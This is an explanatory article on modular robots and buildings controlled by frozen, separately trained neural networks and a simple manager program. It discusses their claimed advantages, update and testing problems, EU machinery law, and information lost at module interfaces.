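# Robots and buildings run by separate frozen AI modules and a simple manager program: design, advantages and failures

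## What the design is and where it comes from

A robot made of frozen modules runs on several neural networks that engineers trained separately, each for one job, such as recognising objects in camera images or moving the legs. The networks stop changing once the robot goes into service. A simple hand-written program with no intelligence of its own passes data between them and selects which one controls the body at any moment. The same design can run a building, controlling doors and lifts instead of legs. Its supporters expect such a machine to be easier to repair, test and trust than one controlled by a single large network, though most current robotics research takes the single-network approach.

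A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another, for example the brightness of every pixel in a photograph into a score for "cup" and a score for "chair". Its weights are the numbers inside it that determine how it responds, and there are often millions or billions of them. To train the network, a computer runs it on many examples, measures how far each answer is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A network that controls walking is usually scored on how well it stays upright and moves as commanded over many attempts in simulation.

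A policy is a network or rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, defines it more exactly as a mapping from the current observations, with or without an instruction in words, to the next few actions. A module is a separately trained network with one job and a fixed set of inputs and outputs. A walking module is also a policy, but a vision module is not, because it outputs a description rather than an action. A module is frozen if its weights stay fixed once it is in use. It may still have a running state, which is what it remembers while operating, such as the last few images. The manager program is the hand-written code that joins the modules, and an interface is the agreed form in which one module's output reaches another.

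### One errand, step by step

One hypothetical example is a care home robot with two legs, cameras, a microphone, a touchscreen and a tray. It runs on a vision module, a walking module, an emotion module and a manager program of a few dozen lines. It has no arms, which keeps the list of parts short, but a grasping module would be added in the same way as the others.

A nurse taps "water" and "room 4" on the screen. The manager program looks up both choices in a table that the installer typed in. The table matches water to the dispenser in the pantry, and lists the points to pass on the way to each place. The program now has its steps: walk to the pantry, wait for a full cup, walk to room 4, and play a recorded greeting.

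The vision module receives new camera images several times a second. It sends back the robot's position, which it calculates from markers on the corridor walls, and a list of what is in view. Each entry in the list has a label, a distance in metres and a confidence between 0 and 1. The manager program compares the position with the next point on the route and sends the walking module two numbers, a forward speed and a rate of turn. The walking module combines these with readings from the joints and a tilt sensor, and sends commands to the motors. When the robot comes within half a metre of the dispenser, the manager program sends a speed of zero and waits until a scale under the tray registers the weight of a full cup.

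The emotion module receives microphone sound and the part of the image that shows a face, and outputs a number for how distressed the person seems. It also keeps a mood level for the robot, which changes gradually with recent encounters and sets the tone of the recorded voice. If a resident steps into the corridor in tears, the distress number passes a threshold in the manager program, which halts the legs, plays a reassuring sentence and pages the nurse.

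The robot's errand exists only as a place in the manager program's list of steps, and no part of the robot represents a thirsty person in room 4. The vision module produces the same kind of list whether the robot is bringing water or clean towels, and the walking module receives speeds but no destination.

Real walking modules come close to the imagined one. In *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a Unitree G1 humanoid on a single frozen policy that issued commands fifty times a second. The policy covered walking, running and getting up after a fall, with no outside program switching between them. The boundary between modules is therefore partly the designer's choice, since another team could have trained a separate module for getting up and used a manager program to switch to it.

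The closest published match to the whole design is a wheeled robot with one arm, described in *OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024). It uses ready-made networks to find named objects and choose a grip, with no further training. These are joined in what the paper calls "a simple linear chain of steps", in which the robot goes to the object, grasps it, goes to the destination and drops it. In ten unfamiliar homes, the robot completed 58.5% of its pick-and-drop tasks, and 82.4% once the team had cleared clutter and set aside ambiguous or awkward objects. Unlike the pure design, it used hand-written code rather than networks to plan routes and release objects, and it had no emotion module. The manager program also never had to resolve conflicts between modules, because the order of steps was fixed.

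A building can work the same way. Its vision module takes in all the camera feeds and might report four people waiting on the second floor and a trolley blocking a fire door. A lift module sends cars to waiting passengers, and another module runs the cleaning machines. A manager program passes reports between the modules, locks the outer doors at ten and stops the cleaning machines when someone walks into their path. Unlike the robot, whose modules must take turns using one body, the building has many things moving at once, often out of sight of one another.

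### Designs that look similar

A mixture-of-experts network, a common form for large language models, also has a mechanism that picks among its parts, called experts. For each token (a fragment of text), a router multiplies the token's list of numbers x by a table of weights W to give every expert i a score h_i. It turns the scores into shares, g_i = exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j), runs only the few experts with the largest shares, and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its expert's share. Unlike a manager program, the router is typically trained together with all the experts, so that each part adapts to the others (*FlexOlmo*, 2025).

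So nobody decides what each expert ends up doing. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) took the twenty text features that best predicted when each expert in one layer of the model gpt-oss-20b would run, and grouped them by meaning. Each expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with one group for an expert with a single coherent subject and about 16.6 for random assignment. Nobody could name such an expert's job, let alone remove the expert and test it alone. Some designs fall in between, though. In *FlexOlmo*, developers train each expert separately alongside a shared public model, and can add or remove an expert by adding or removing its entry in the router.

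A team of AI agents differs in another way, because each agent is usually a complete language model that takes a goal in words, chooses its own steps and sends messages to the others, while the walking module accepts two speeds and has no steps to choose. The design is easier to confuse with a system in which a single agent replaces the manager program. *MAESTRO* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a vision-language model (a network trained on both images and text) a library of robot tools for perception, planning and control. The model writes a program that calls the tools, checks the resulting images, and rewrites the program when a step fails. The tools resemble modules, but the model can call them in a sequence that no engineer wrote.

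Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built an intermediate system in *TiPToP*. Frozen networks estimate depth, outline objects, propose possible grips and state the goal formally. A planning program then searches for a series of movements that reaches the goal. If a drinks can blocks the crackers, the planner can find a plan that moves the can first. The planner does not learn, but it uses a three-dimensional model of the scene, which the manager program in the pure design lacks. Evidence from either system is more relevant to the modules than to the manager.

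The third neighbouring design is the jointly trained system, in which engineers train the parts together on the final task. Its best-known form in robotics is the vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *APT* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a large pretrained vision-language model encodes the images and words, and an "action expert" that starts from random weights learns to produce movements as the two train together. Each recorded demonstration contains many pairs of image and movement but only one instruction, so the action expert can learn to predict movements from the images without using the words. The modular care-home robot avoids this problem because a lookup table, not a network, processes the words "room 4".

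Joint training is attractive because a robot's body is hard to divide into parts that can be controlled separately. Lifting a cup shifts the robot's balance, and taking a step changes what its arm can reach. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* recounts that older robots used separate controllers for legs and arms, so they had to walk, stop, steady themselves, grasp and then walk on. *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement by the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes one network that links every sensor to every motor, with a learned whole-body controller in place of 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

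### Function or behaviour

The idea of dividing a robot's control into parts is much older than the networks. Classical robotics divided the work by function: sensing, building a map, planning, carrying out the plan, and driving the motors. Each stage passed information to the next. Shakey, an early mobile robot in this tradition, planned with symbols, and its engineers had to write its model of the world by hand.

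Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued from the mid-1980s for dividing a robot's work by behaviour instead of by function. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986) points out that a robot built as a chain of functions does nothing until every link exists. The bottom layer of Brooks's robot avoided obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places that looked reachable. Each layer ran all the way from sensors to motors, so the robot worked in a limited way once the first layer was built. Brooks debugged that layer thoroughly before adding another, and then left it alone: "We never alter that system." Higher layers could override it by a fixed rule. This is a clear precedent for freezing modules, although his were small hand-written machines, and *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) says that the work had nothing to do with neural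 networks.

Brooks also rejected central control. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, considers this more distinctive of Brooks's proposal than the rejection of internal models, for which it was famous. Critics doubted how widely the approach could apply. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, accepted that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that perception, learning and control eventually require concepts.

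In practice, robot designers settled on a mixture of modules for functions and modules for behaviours. Bryson and Stein, in *Modularity and Specialized Learning in the Organization of Behaviour*, reviewed some fifteen years of such work and found that, besides skills like walking or grooming, robots needed a part that selects the next action and a part that watches the surroundings for anything urgent. The care-home robot follows this pattern. Vision is a function that serves every errand, walking is a behaviour, and the manager program selects actions and watches for anything urgent. The manager restores the central control that Brooks removed, but in a very simple form.

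Pretrained networks made the design practical for a small team. Liu and colleagues did not have to teach a robot what a soda can looks like, because networks trained on large public datasets could already recognize one. But the same progress has moved most of the field toward joint training. Shi and colleagues call end-to-end training today's dominant route to general-purpose robots, and Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents one general model that performs as well as versions tuned for single tasks. Sridharan, in *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models*, regrets this narrowing of the field and argues for architectures in which deep networks are one tool among many.

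### The promised advantages

Supporters make five claims for the design, and all of them are open to test.

Modules should be replaceable, so that a care home can install a better vision module without retraining the one that controls the legs. Shen and colleagues swapped improved 3D reconstruction networks into their system, and Liu and colleagues tried several grasping modules in the same robot and kept the one that did almost 50% better, in relative terms, than the runner-up. Brooks noted in 1986 that anyone who changes one piece must either keep its interfaces the same or change the neighbouring pieces to match. Better modules may also achieve little without good code around them. When Shi and colleagues kept their full set of tools but removed the supporting code that guided and checked their use, average progress on tasks fell from 76.9% to 33.0%. Their manager was a language model,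 so the result applies only loosely to a manager made of a few dozen fixed lines of code, but it suggests that a good share of the difficulty lies in coordinating the modules.

An engineer should be able to trace a fault to a particular step by reading what each module received and sent. Liu and colleagues found that 9.3% of attempts failed because the robot could not find the right object in its stored map, 8.0% because of a difficult grip, and 7.5% because of hardware. The cause of some failures is still unclear. The robot failed to find a "grey eye glass box" but succeeded with a "grey eyeglass box", and the fault could lie with the vision network or with the person who typed the request.

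The third promised advantage is independent testing. A laboratory can test the vision module on a million stored photographs and the walking module on a treadmill before connecting them. Bryson and Stein warn that dividing the problem gains nothing if putting the pieces back together is harder than the original problem.

The modules' weights are also meant to stay fixed after release. After 300 days in a corridor, the robot still runs the weights that passed inspection, so it cannot pick up bad habits from its residents by retraining on their behavior. The mood level and the corridor can still change.

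The last claim is that no single mind is in charge, because no part of the robot has an overall aim or the means to plan for one, and the manager program is too simple to acquire either. Eric Drexler had a similar hope when he proposed building even very capable AI out of narrow services. Brooks's own robots are a reason for caution. Two toy cars called Tom and Jerry each had one layer that steered away from obstacles and another that drove toward anything moving, and together the layers made the cars chase things while keeping a little distance. Brooks presented this as a successful example of seemingly goal-directed behaviour arising from parts that had no such goal.

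## What freezing a module fixes and what it leaves open

Fixed weights are the easiest of the five promised advantages to deliver. An engineer can keep the weights in read-only storage and compare them each morning with the file that passed inspection. How useful that guarantee is depends on how much of a robot's behaviour comes from its weights.

### The definition, tried on three cases

At each moment t, a module receives an input x_t, such as the latest camera image, and combines it with its running state h_t. It produces an output y_t and a new running state:

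(y_t, h_{t+1}) = f(x_t, h_t; θ)

A module is frozen over a period if its weights, θ, stay the same throughout. Its input, x_t, and memory, h_t, can still change. Freezing therefore fixes how the module would respond to any given combination of input and memory, but not which combinations it will encounter.

The care-home robot's emotion module has a memory of this kind. After a week among distressed residents, its mood level may have sunk so far that the robot greets a cheerful visitor in a subdued voice, when it would have used a brighter one on the first day. Reinstalling the module's frozen weights would change nothing, because only the stored mood has changed. If the mood level resets every night, a tester can cover one full day and learn something about every later day. If it builds up over 300 days, a one-week test misses most of the states it can reach.

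A frozen language model that reads a growing log is a harder case, because text in the log can have much of the same effect as new training. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, describe a humanoid robot on which the language model Claude Opus 5.5 reviews saved camera frames and notes on past attempts. It then rewrites the phrases, such as "the trash", that specify what a vision network should find. In four runs where the original phrase often failed, the new phrases raised the share of later frames in which the vision network found the object from 18.9% to 78.3%. The same model also rewrote the robot's test for whether a grasp had succeeded. False reports of success on an empty hand fell from 42% to 14%, but the rate at which the robot missed an object it was holding rose from 29% to 45%. Neither network's weights changed, so both meet the definition of frozen, yet most people would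 say that the robot had learned something, and that part of what it learned made it worse at detecting held objects.

A log is harmless in this respect if nothing reads it back. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) rely on that condition in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. The fixed decision layer of their robot system keeps a growing record of past episodes, but the record does not affect which module the layer selects. The manager program in the care-home robot can likewise log everything that happens, provided that no module takes the log as an input. If a module does, the log becomes part of the running state and needs testing like any other memory.

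A claim that a module is frozen means little unless it gives the version number and the period it covers. If the manufacturer replaces a module every month, θ is constant for a month and then jumps, so the robot's behaviour changes over a year even though each version is frozen. A manufacturer could even retrain the module every night on the day's recordings and install the result by morning. The robot would then in effect be a learning machine, although its module would be frozen for nearly 24 hours at a time.

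It is easy to check whether a module has really stayed frozen. Qin and colleagues measured how far their decision layer's weights had moved from the released values, ‖θ_t − θ_0‖ / ‖θ_0‖, and also gave the layer the same 100 situations after each of 20 rounds of training elsewhere in the system. The outputs matched byte for byte. In three comparison systems that allowed the weights to change, the measure ended between 1.34 and 2.36, meaning the weights had moved by more than their original size.

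### From "it passed its tests" to "it stays safe"

The usual safety argument for freezing a module is that it passed its tests and cannot change, so it stays safe. The full argument needs five premises.

1. The module behaved safely on the inputs in the test.
2. Its weights have not changed since.
3. In service it meets inputs and running states like those in the test.
4. The robot's body and surroundings respond to its outputs as they did then.
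5. The other modules and the manager program use its outputs as they did then.

Freezing secures only the premise about weights. The short version leaves the last three unspoken, and each can fail without anyone touching the module.

Ordinary changes can make a module's inputs differ from its test data. In simulation, Ren and colleagues gave their humanoid a movement that a person had demonstrated on an object lying on the floor, then raised the object on a support. The robot lifted an apple in all ten attempts at floor level, nine at 10 cm, six at 20 cm, one at 30 cm and none from 40 cm upwards. The network controlling the body had the same weights at every height. The demonstrated movement, rather than the network, may account for some of the limit, but in either case tests at floor level alone would have missed it.

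Unfamiliar inputs can also come from inside the robot, even when nothing in the outside world has changed. Qin and colleagues trained each of their modules alone, always from the same starting position. When one module took over from another during a task, it had to start from arm positions that it had never seen in training and would never have produced itself.

Hardware also ages. If a gear in the robot's knee develops some play, the walking module sends the same command as before, but the leg moves later or less far. A frozen module can handle only as much variation as its training included, whereas a controller that kept learning might adjust to the looser joint. Freezing the software therefore makes maintenance of the body more important. The European Union's machinery rules, discussed below, already require manufacturers to list the parts subject to wear and the criteria for replacing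 them. For a robot with a frozen walking module, a sensible criterion would be the amount of play the module tolerated in testing, which the gear may exceed well before it is likely to break.

### Why an update to one module can break another

The premise about neighbouring modules fails in a less obvious way, because the change that breaks it is often an improvement.

Suppose the care-home robot's old vision module reads distances 20 cm short. The installer notices that the robot stops too early at the dispenser and lowers the stopping distance in the manager program from 50 cm to 30 cm, so the robot now stops 50 cm away, as intended. A year later the care home installs a vision module that measures correctly, and the robot stops 30 cm away, perhaps with its tray against the dispenser. The new module does better than the old one on every vision test, and the interface has not changed, since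 both modules report distance in metres. The robot stops too close because the stopping distance in the manager program still compensates for the old module's error.

Software engineers call this entanglement. Qin and colleagues cite a catalogue of such problems by Sculley and colleagues, in which entanglement and "undeclared consumers" make it hard to limit the effects of retraining one component. An undeclared consumer is a program that uses a module's output without the module's developers knowing. For example, a contractor might write a script that schedules cleaning machines based on the vision module's count of people. If people who don't know about the script then approve a new vision module that also counts people behind glass, the cleaning machines could stop coming out.

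Ren and colleagues measured the effects of a swap by running their system in simulation with six different whole-body movement networks and keeping everything else the same. With one network, CHIP, the system opened a cabinet door in 46 of 60 attempts but lifted an apple in none of 20. With another, Anchor 1, it opened the door every time and lifted the apple in 18 of 20. An engineer who tested only the door would have accepted CHIP with some reservations and missed its failure with the apple. Part of the system around the network kept learning during these trials, which partly helped it adapt to each network.

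Swaps can also go smoothly. In *AEROS*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) loaded new modules into a simulated robot arm while it was running and report 100% task success afterwards. Each module came with a manifest listing its inputs, outputs and dependencies. The manager was a planner with memory and a model of the world rather than a few dozen fixed lines of code, so it could adapt to a new module in ways that the pure design cannot. A manifest would not have revealed the stopping-distance error, because the types and units matched. Finding that error requires testing the whole robot after every update, so testing modules independently saves less work than it was supposed to.

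### What separate, frozen versions make easier

None of this makes freezing pointless. It has practical benefits in maintenance, which hold up better than the safety argument does.

Freezing a module makes it easier to trace a fault to a particular version. If the robot begins to stumble in March and the only change since February was version 7 of the walking module, the engineer can start by checking that version. Qin and colleagues caution that knowing which version was running when behaviour changed does not establish that it caused the change, since the surroundings and the results of repeated tests also vary. To test this, the engineer has to restore version 6, leave everything else alone and repeat the task. This is possible with a modular robot, but with one large network the engineer can only restore the whole previous version, not just the part that walks.

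Separate weights also protect old skills from new ones. When engineers train a single network on a new task, the training changes weights that earlier tasks depend on, and performance on those tasks can collapse, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Adding a separate grasping module leaves the walking module's weights unchanged. Qin and colleagues present this as a consequence of the design and did not test it across tasks. They did see robot arms lose ability with continued training on one task. In two comparison systems that kept updating their policies, the share of attempts that achieved nothing rose from 28% to 68% and from 29% to 87% over 20 rounds, as the arms lost their earlier ability to bring the parts together.

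The third benefit is that a release can be reversed. Restoring version 6 takes minutes and brings back exactly the old weights, but the surroundings may have changed. If the home was carpeted in April, version 6 may do worse on its return than it did in February. A rollback can also miss records kept outside the weights. In the rollback experiment of Qin and colleagues, each module had a record of its best past score that was not restored with the weights, so a module could still be compared with a version that no longer existed.

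### Catching a bad release

The same experiment compared three policies for handling updates. Two simulated robot arms had to work together to fit a peg into a hole in a plate. The system retrained four modules in rounds and offered each new set as a candidate for release. In three of the 13 rounds of each run, Qin and colleagues deliberately damaged the candidate by adding random noise to the weights of every module. They did four runs with different random seeds, so each policy was tested on twelve damaged candidates.

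One policy released every candidate. Another ran the candidate and the current version for 30 fresh attempts each, and released the candidate only if its average reward (the simulator's score for progress on the task) was no more than 10% below the current version's. The last released every candidate but restored the previous version if reward fell more than 15% below its recent median.

| Release policy | Damaged versions caught | Average drop in reward when damage arrived | Undamaged versions refused or reversed |
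|---|---|---|---|
| No check | none | 14.5% | none |
| Test before release | 12 of 12 | no measurable drop | 22.5% refused |
| Detection after release | 9 of 12 | 17.6% | none reversed |

The perfect score is not very informative because Qin and colleagues chose enough noise to reduce performance by well over 10%. The twelve damaged versions lost between 16.0% and 36.4%, so a test with a 10% limit was almost certain to stop them. The experiment shows that the mechanism works when the damage is large, but it provides little evidence about the small regressions that real retraining is likely to produce.

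The 22.5% figure is more useful, though the runs varied widely. Two refused no undamaged versions, and the other two refused 40% and 50%. Not all of these refusals were mistakes, because "undamaged" means only that no noise was added, and ordinary training sometimes makes a module worse. This refusal rate is probably acceptable for a care home, because the robot keeps running its previous version when an update is refused.

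Detection after release missed all three damaged versions in one run and none in the others. In that run, the detector measured drops of 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%, just within what it was set to tolerate. When it did catch a damaged version, the robot had already performed badly for a round. A bad round in a simulator only loses some reward, but in a corridor it may break someone's hip, so a home with frail residents has good reason to test versions before release and keep the detector as a backup.

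Both checks have weaknesses that matter more over a long service life. The test compares each candidate only with the version before it. If every monthly release were 9% worse than the last, each would pass, and after a year the robot would earn 0.91¹² ≈ 32% of its original reward. Comparing candidates with the first approved version as well would catch this decline. Thirty attempts are also too few to reveal rare accidents, since a fault that occurs once in a hundred attempts has a 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% chance of never appearing.

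The set-up resembled the pure design in that a fixed timetable decided which module acted and no intelligence sat above the modules. The timetable gave poor results, which are covered in the discussion of the manager program. The set-up differed from the pure design in that the noise affected all four modules at once, so the experiment did not test whether updating one module disrupts the unchanged ones.

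### A frozen network with a learned correction

The humanoid of Ren and colleagues illustrates a compromise that is tempting when a frozen module is nearly good enough. A person demonstrates a task on video, and software converts the movement into a reference motion for the robot. A frozen network called ScaleBFM then controls the whole body fifty times a second to follow that motion. It follows imperfectly, and in one simulated task the hand ended a median of 4.6 cm from its target, far enough to spoil a grasp.

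Retraining the network is the obvious remedy. Ren and colleagues leave it alone and alter the command it receives. If the hand tends to stop 4 cm short, a command aimed 4 cm further brings it to the right place. The necessary shift depends on posture and direction, so a small second network, the actor, adjusts it at every step:

u_t = clip(u_{t−1} + Δu_t)

The total shift is u_t, and Δu_t is the actor's latest adjustment, which is at most 5 mm. The "clip" operation keeps the total within fixed limits. The shift starts at zero when the hand begins its final approach and gradually returns to zero after the hand has closed.

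The actor learns from the robot's own attempts. After each attempt, a group of small networks learns to predict where a given series of commands will move the hand. The actor then trains on those predictions, changing its weights to reduce the predicted squared distance between hand and target during the pause before the hand closes. Failed grasps are as useful as successful ones because the method needs only the measured path of the hand. The actor and the prediction networks start from scratch for each step of a task in each session. The robot explores during the first five attempts, then the networks retrain in the background while it carries on.

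On the real robot, floor pick-ups succeeded in 15 of 60 attempts (25%) without the learned correction and in 38 of 60 (63%) with it. Differences in setup may have affected this comparison, because calibration varied between sessions and the camera was also adjusted for the apple session with the correction. In a simulation with matched random placements, first-try success also rose, from 47.8% to 72.2%. A constant shift, estimated once during warm-up, succeeded in 29 of 60 attempts on the real robot, so a hand-written program could provide more than half of the improvement without training a network.

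Only part of the design is frozen. ScaleBFM's weights are fixed, but those of the actor and the predicting networks change after every attempt, so the robot as a whole learns in use. An inspection on Monday therefore doesn't cover the actor that will be running on Tuesday. The limits on the shift partly make up for this, because an inspector can test shifts at the edges of the permitted range, knowing that learning can't push the command any further. This is a weaker guarantee than fixed weights, and how reassuring it is depends on the task, since a few extra centimetres of reach matter much more near someone's face than near a drinks can.

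To stay within the pure design, a builder could let the actor learn during installation and then freeze it too. That would bring back the problem of worn hardware, because the actor's corrections would fit the joints as they were at installation. Ren and colleagues also depart from the design by using a language model, instead of a manager program, to choose the objects, the points of contact and the tests for success.

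### How the law treats fixed and self-changing systems

European law makes a similar distinction, but based on behaviour rather than weights. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which governs machinery safety from 20 January 2027, singles out systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that perform safety functions. According to a summary by the European Parliament, a third party must assess such systems. In the care-home robot, a vision module performs a safety function if it halts the legs when a resident steps in front of them, but not if it only recognises cups.

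The regulation's list of definitions omits "self-evolving", and specialists disagree about whether the term covers a frozen network. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) tells clients that the category excludes systems that cannot learn or evolve, and systems whose training is complete. But the certification company Intertek (2025) includes reinforcement learning "even if 'frozen' post-training". It reasons that a trained network's unexpected behaviours are a kind of evolution that happens in training and appears in operation.

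Osborne Clarke's reading fits the wording better. The regulation requires manufacturers to assess hazards that might arise during a machine's lifecycle from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which makes most sense if the evolution happens after the sale. Intertek earns money from certification, so it has an interest in a broad reading. Its underlying worry is still sound, because a network's responses to unfamiliar inputs are hard to predict whether or not its weights can change. The European Commission's official guide may settle the point, though it will not be binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated on 11 November 2026, reports that the first chapters have been released but that the editors have not yet fully approved the text on AI safety functions.

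Freezing a module may matter less under upcoming EU rules. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may" adapt after it enters service, which suggests that a system can qualify without adapting. Mücke and Hubert (2025) apply the definition to YOLO, a common object-recognition network, and find no such adaptiveness when its developers train it once, offline. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the Commission to write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Those requirements will apply to AI that serves as a safety component, with no exemption for systems that have stopped learning. Under the same regulation, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components, again without distinguishing fixed software from software that changes itself.

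Some duties apply to every machine that runs safety software, frozen or not. The machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of any modification. A log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. Numbered, frozen modules make these duties easy to meet. A system like that of Ren and colleagues would face a harder requirement, because the rules forbid a machine from changing its settings, even while it learns, where the change could lead to a hazardous situation. Its maker would have to show that the limits on the correction are tight enough.

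The law defines a "substantial modification" as a change to a machine that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates or increases a risk calling for new protective measures. A monthly update that the manufacturer planned from the start does not meet that definition. Installing another company's vision module might, if a care home does it on its own initiative, and this makes replaceable modules somewhat less attractive.

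Never updating the software also carries risks. Van der Zwaan (2026), an executive at the software-tools company Solid Sands, argues that the old practice of freezing a product's software tools, certifying the product and then avoiding changes no longer suits modern machinery. He has a commercial interest in this view, but the regulation does require control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks, and attackers keep finding new methods after the weights are frozen.

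## What is lost when modules pass information to each other

A frozen module can respond only to the information it receives, however thoroughly engineers have tested it. The care-home robot's cameras record the whole corridor, but the rest of the robot receives only a short list of labels and numbers. If the list omits or distorts something, the next module usually cannot recover it. Because that module's weights are fixed, it also cannot learn which errors the previous module tends to make.

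### What a message has to contain

In the errand described earlier, the walking module received only a speed and a rate of turn. Suppose its replacement steps around obstacles by itself. It needs the obstacles' positions, so the manager program now forwards it messages from the vision module. One message might look like this:

| Field | Value | Why the walking module needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Picture taken at | 14:03:07.200, robot's clock | To allow for how far the robot has moved since |
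| Frame and units | Metres from the hips, x ahead, y to the left | The camera is in the head, and with the head turned 20°, an object 2.4 m away would seem to be 82 cm to one side of its true place |
| Object number | 17 | To connect this report with earlier ones, even if the label changes |
| Label | Person, confidence 0.92 | To leave more room for people than for furniture |
| Position of nearest edge | x = 2.40, y = 0.30 | To avoid the object |
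| Position error | Under 0.15 m in 95% of cases | To set a safety margin |
| Velocity | Unknown | To keep a missing measurement from passing as a speed of zero |
| Area out of view | Everything beyond y = 1.0 | To keep an unseen area from passing as an empty one |

Even when two modules both use metres, "position" could mean an object's nearest edge in one and its centre in the other. For a two-metre bed seen end-on, those are a metre apart. Both are numbers in metres, so a program that checks only types and units would accept either.

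Missing values need the same care, because programs often store a missing number as zero. Zero is a valid velocity, so a walking module that received it might treat a moving resident as standing still and pass close in front of them. An empty list of obstacles is also ambiguous, because the corridor may be clear or a trolley may be blocking the camera.

*Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) specifies similar contents for a robot arm. Its step for picking up a can needs the object's identity, its coordinate frame, a confidence value, the nearby obstacles and whether the arm can reach it, all estimated again from current images. A check after each step returns pass, fail or inconclusive. In a drawer-opening trial, when the result was inconclusive, the system observed the scene again before continuing. The system's manager is a large language model, so it is far from the pure design, but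 a hand-written manager program could use the same three-way check.

### What a label leaves out

A label such as "knife" is useful to a program that follows a list of steps, but it leaves out most of what the camera recorded. A module can also receive an object's shape without its meaning. Shi and colleagues report that the grasping network in their system proposes grips that fit an object's geometry without accounting for its use, so the robot may pick up a knife by the blade. Their motion planner modelled the arm but not whatever it was holding, so in a cluttered space the held object could hit something even though the arm stayed clear.

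Objects missing from the list are harder to notice. Another robot running the same system, a four-legged one with wheels and an arm, had to collect all the toys on a table. Its detector never found a strawberry-shaped plush toy, and the system reported the task 100% complete. A manager program would make the same mistake if it treated "no toys in the list" as "no toys on the table".

Vision modules usually report a detection as one position with one confidence score, which also limits the information they can pass on. *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that an obstacle may plausibly be in either of two separate places. If the interface has room for only one position, the vision module has to send one of the two or their average, which may be a spot between them where there is certainly nothing. A wrapper around an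 existing vision module can report a region instead of a point, but this helps only if the receiving module accepts regions.

### When 0.9 does not mean 90%

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the module is right, so that labels with a score of 0.7 are correct 70% of the time. Networks do not automatically produce calibrated scores, so labels with a score of 0.7 may be correct 70% of the time from one vision module and only half the time from another.

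The difference matters when a program acts on the score. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) uses a threshold, typically 0.7, to decide when a robot should gather more information, for instance by moving its wrist camera from 50 cm away to 20 cm. The manager program could apply such a rule in a line of code, but if the care home then installed a vision module with inflated scores, the robot would stop taking second looks at objects it was likely to get wrong. If the interface dropped the score altogether, the walking module would act on every guess as if it were certain.

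Confidence scores also tend to be unreliable when the robot most needs them. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) notes that vision models often give overconfident answers when something blocks the view, an object is new to them or sensors degrade, and that these errors cause plans to fail. Calibration measured on clear pictures of familiar furniture is therefore a poor guide to how reliable the scores will be in a dim corridor with an unfamiliar hoist.

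A machine can safely ignore some doubts. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) estimates how much resolving a doubt would improve a vehicle's plan by working out the best plan for several possible versions of the scene. The manager program cannot do this because it has no model of the world. Its installer can only approximate the method with a fixed rule, such as taking a second look only at objects within a metre of the route.

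Calibrating every module separately does not solve the problem either, as Baral (2026), in *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose*, demonstrates with two simulated modules. One estimates where a moving obstacle is, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.30 m. The other estimates its velocity, with a typical error of 0.20 m/s. Both report their own uncertainty correctly. A program combines the two estimates to predict where the obstacle will be after H seconds, and the typical error of that prediction, σ, follows from

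σ² = σ_p² + H²σ_v² + 2Hρσ_pσ_v

Here σ_p and σ_v are the two modules' errors, and ρ, between −1 and 1, measures how far the errors rise and fall together, as they might if both modules used the same badly adjusted camera. A program that treats the errors as unrelated sets ρ to zero and calculates a σ of 0.67 m for the obstacle's position three seconds ahead. If ρ is really 0.9, the correct figure is 0.88 m, and the program's 95% range contains the obstacle only 86.5% of the time. Neither module reports ρ, so testing the modules separately would not reveal the mistake.

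Baral then simulated a robot that crossed the obstacle's path whenever the predicted risk of collision was below 5%. With ρ at 0.9, ignoring the link between the errors raised collisions from 8.7 to 39.7 per 10,000 crossings. With ρ at −0.9, the errors tended to cancel, and ignoring the link made the robot too cautious. It stopped for an average of 10.9 time steps instead of 6.7, but collided only 1.7 times per 10,000 crossings, against 164 for a robot that used the correct ρ. Accurate uncertainty therefore lets a robot take the risk its designer chose, but doesn't make it safe by itself, and a limit of 5% at every step is generous.

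The rule that stopped the robot was as simple as anything in the manager program. But the modules were sources of random error instead of trained networks, so the simulation shows how the problem arises but doesn't measure how large it is in a real robot.

### Late and unfamiliar inputs

A robot walking at 1.2 m/s covers 24 cm in 200 milliseconds. If the vision module takes that long to process a picture, an obstacle ahead is 24 cm closer than reported when the message arrives. Turning can cause a larger error. A robot turning at 45° per second rotates 9° in the same time, which misplaces an object three metres away by 47 cm sideways.

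A time stamp lets the manager program correct for the robot's own movement if it records when the camera took the picture. If the vision module adds the stamp after 150 ms of processing, a picture that is 200 ms old seems to be only 50 ms old, and the program corrects for 6 cm of movement instead of 24 cm. The correction also doesn't account for other people's movement. A resident walking towards the robot at 1 m/s comes another 20 cm closer in those 200 ms.

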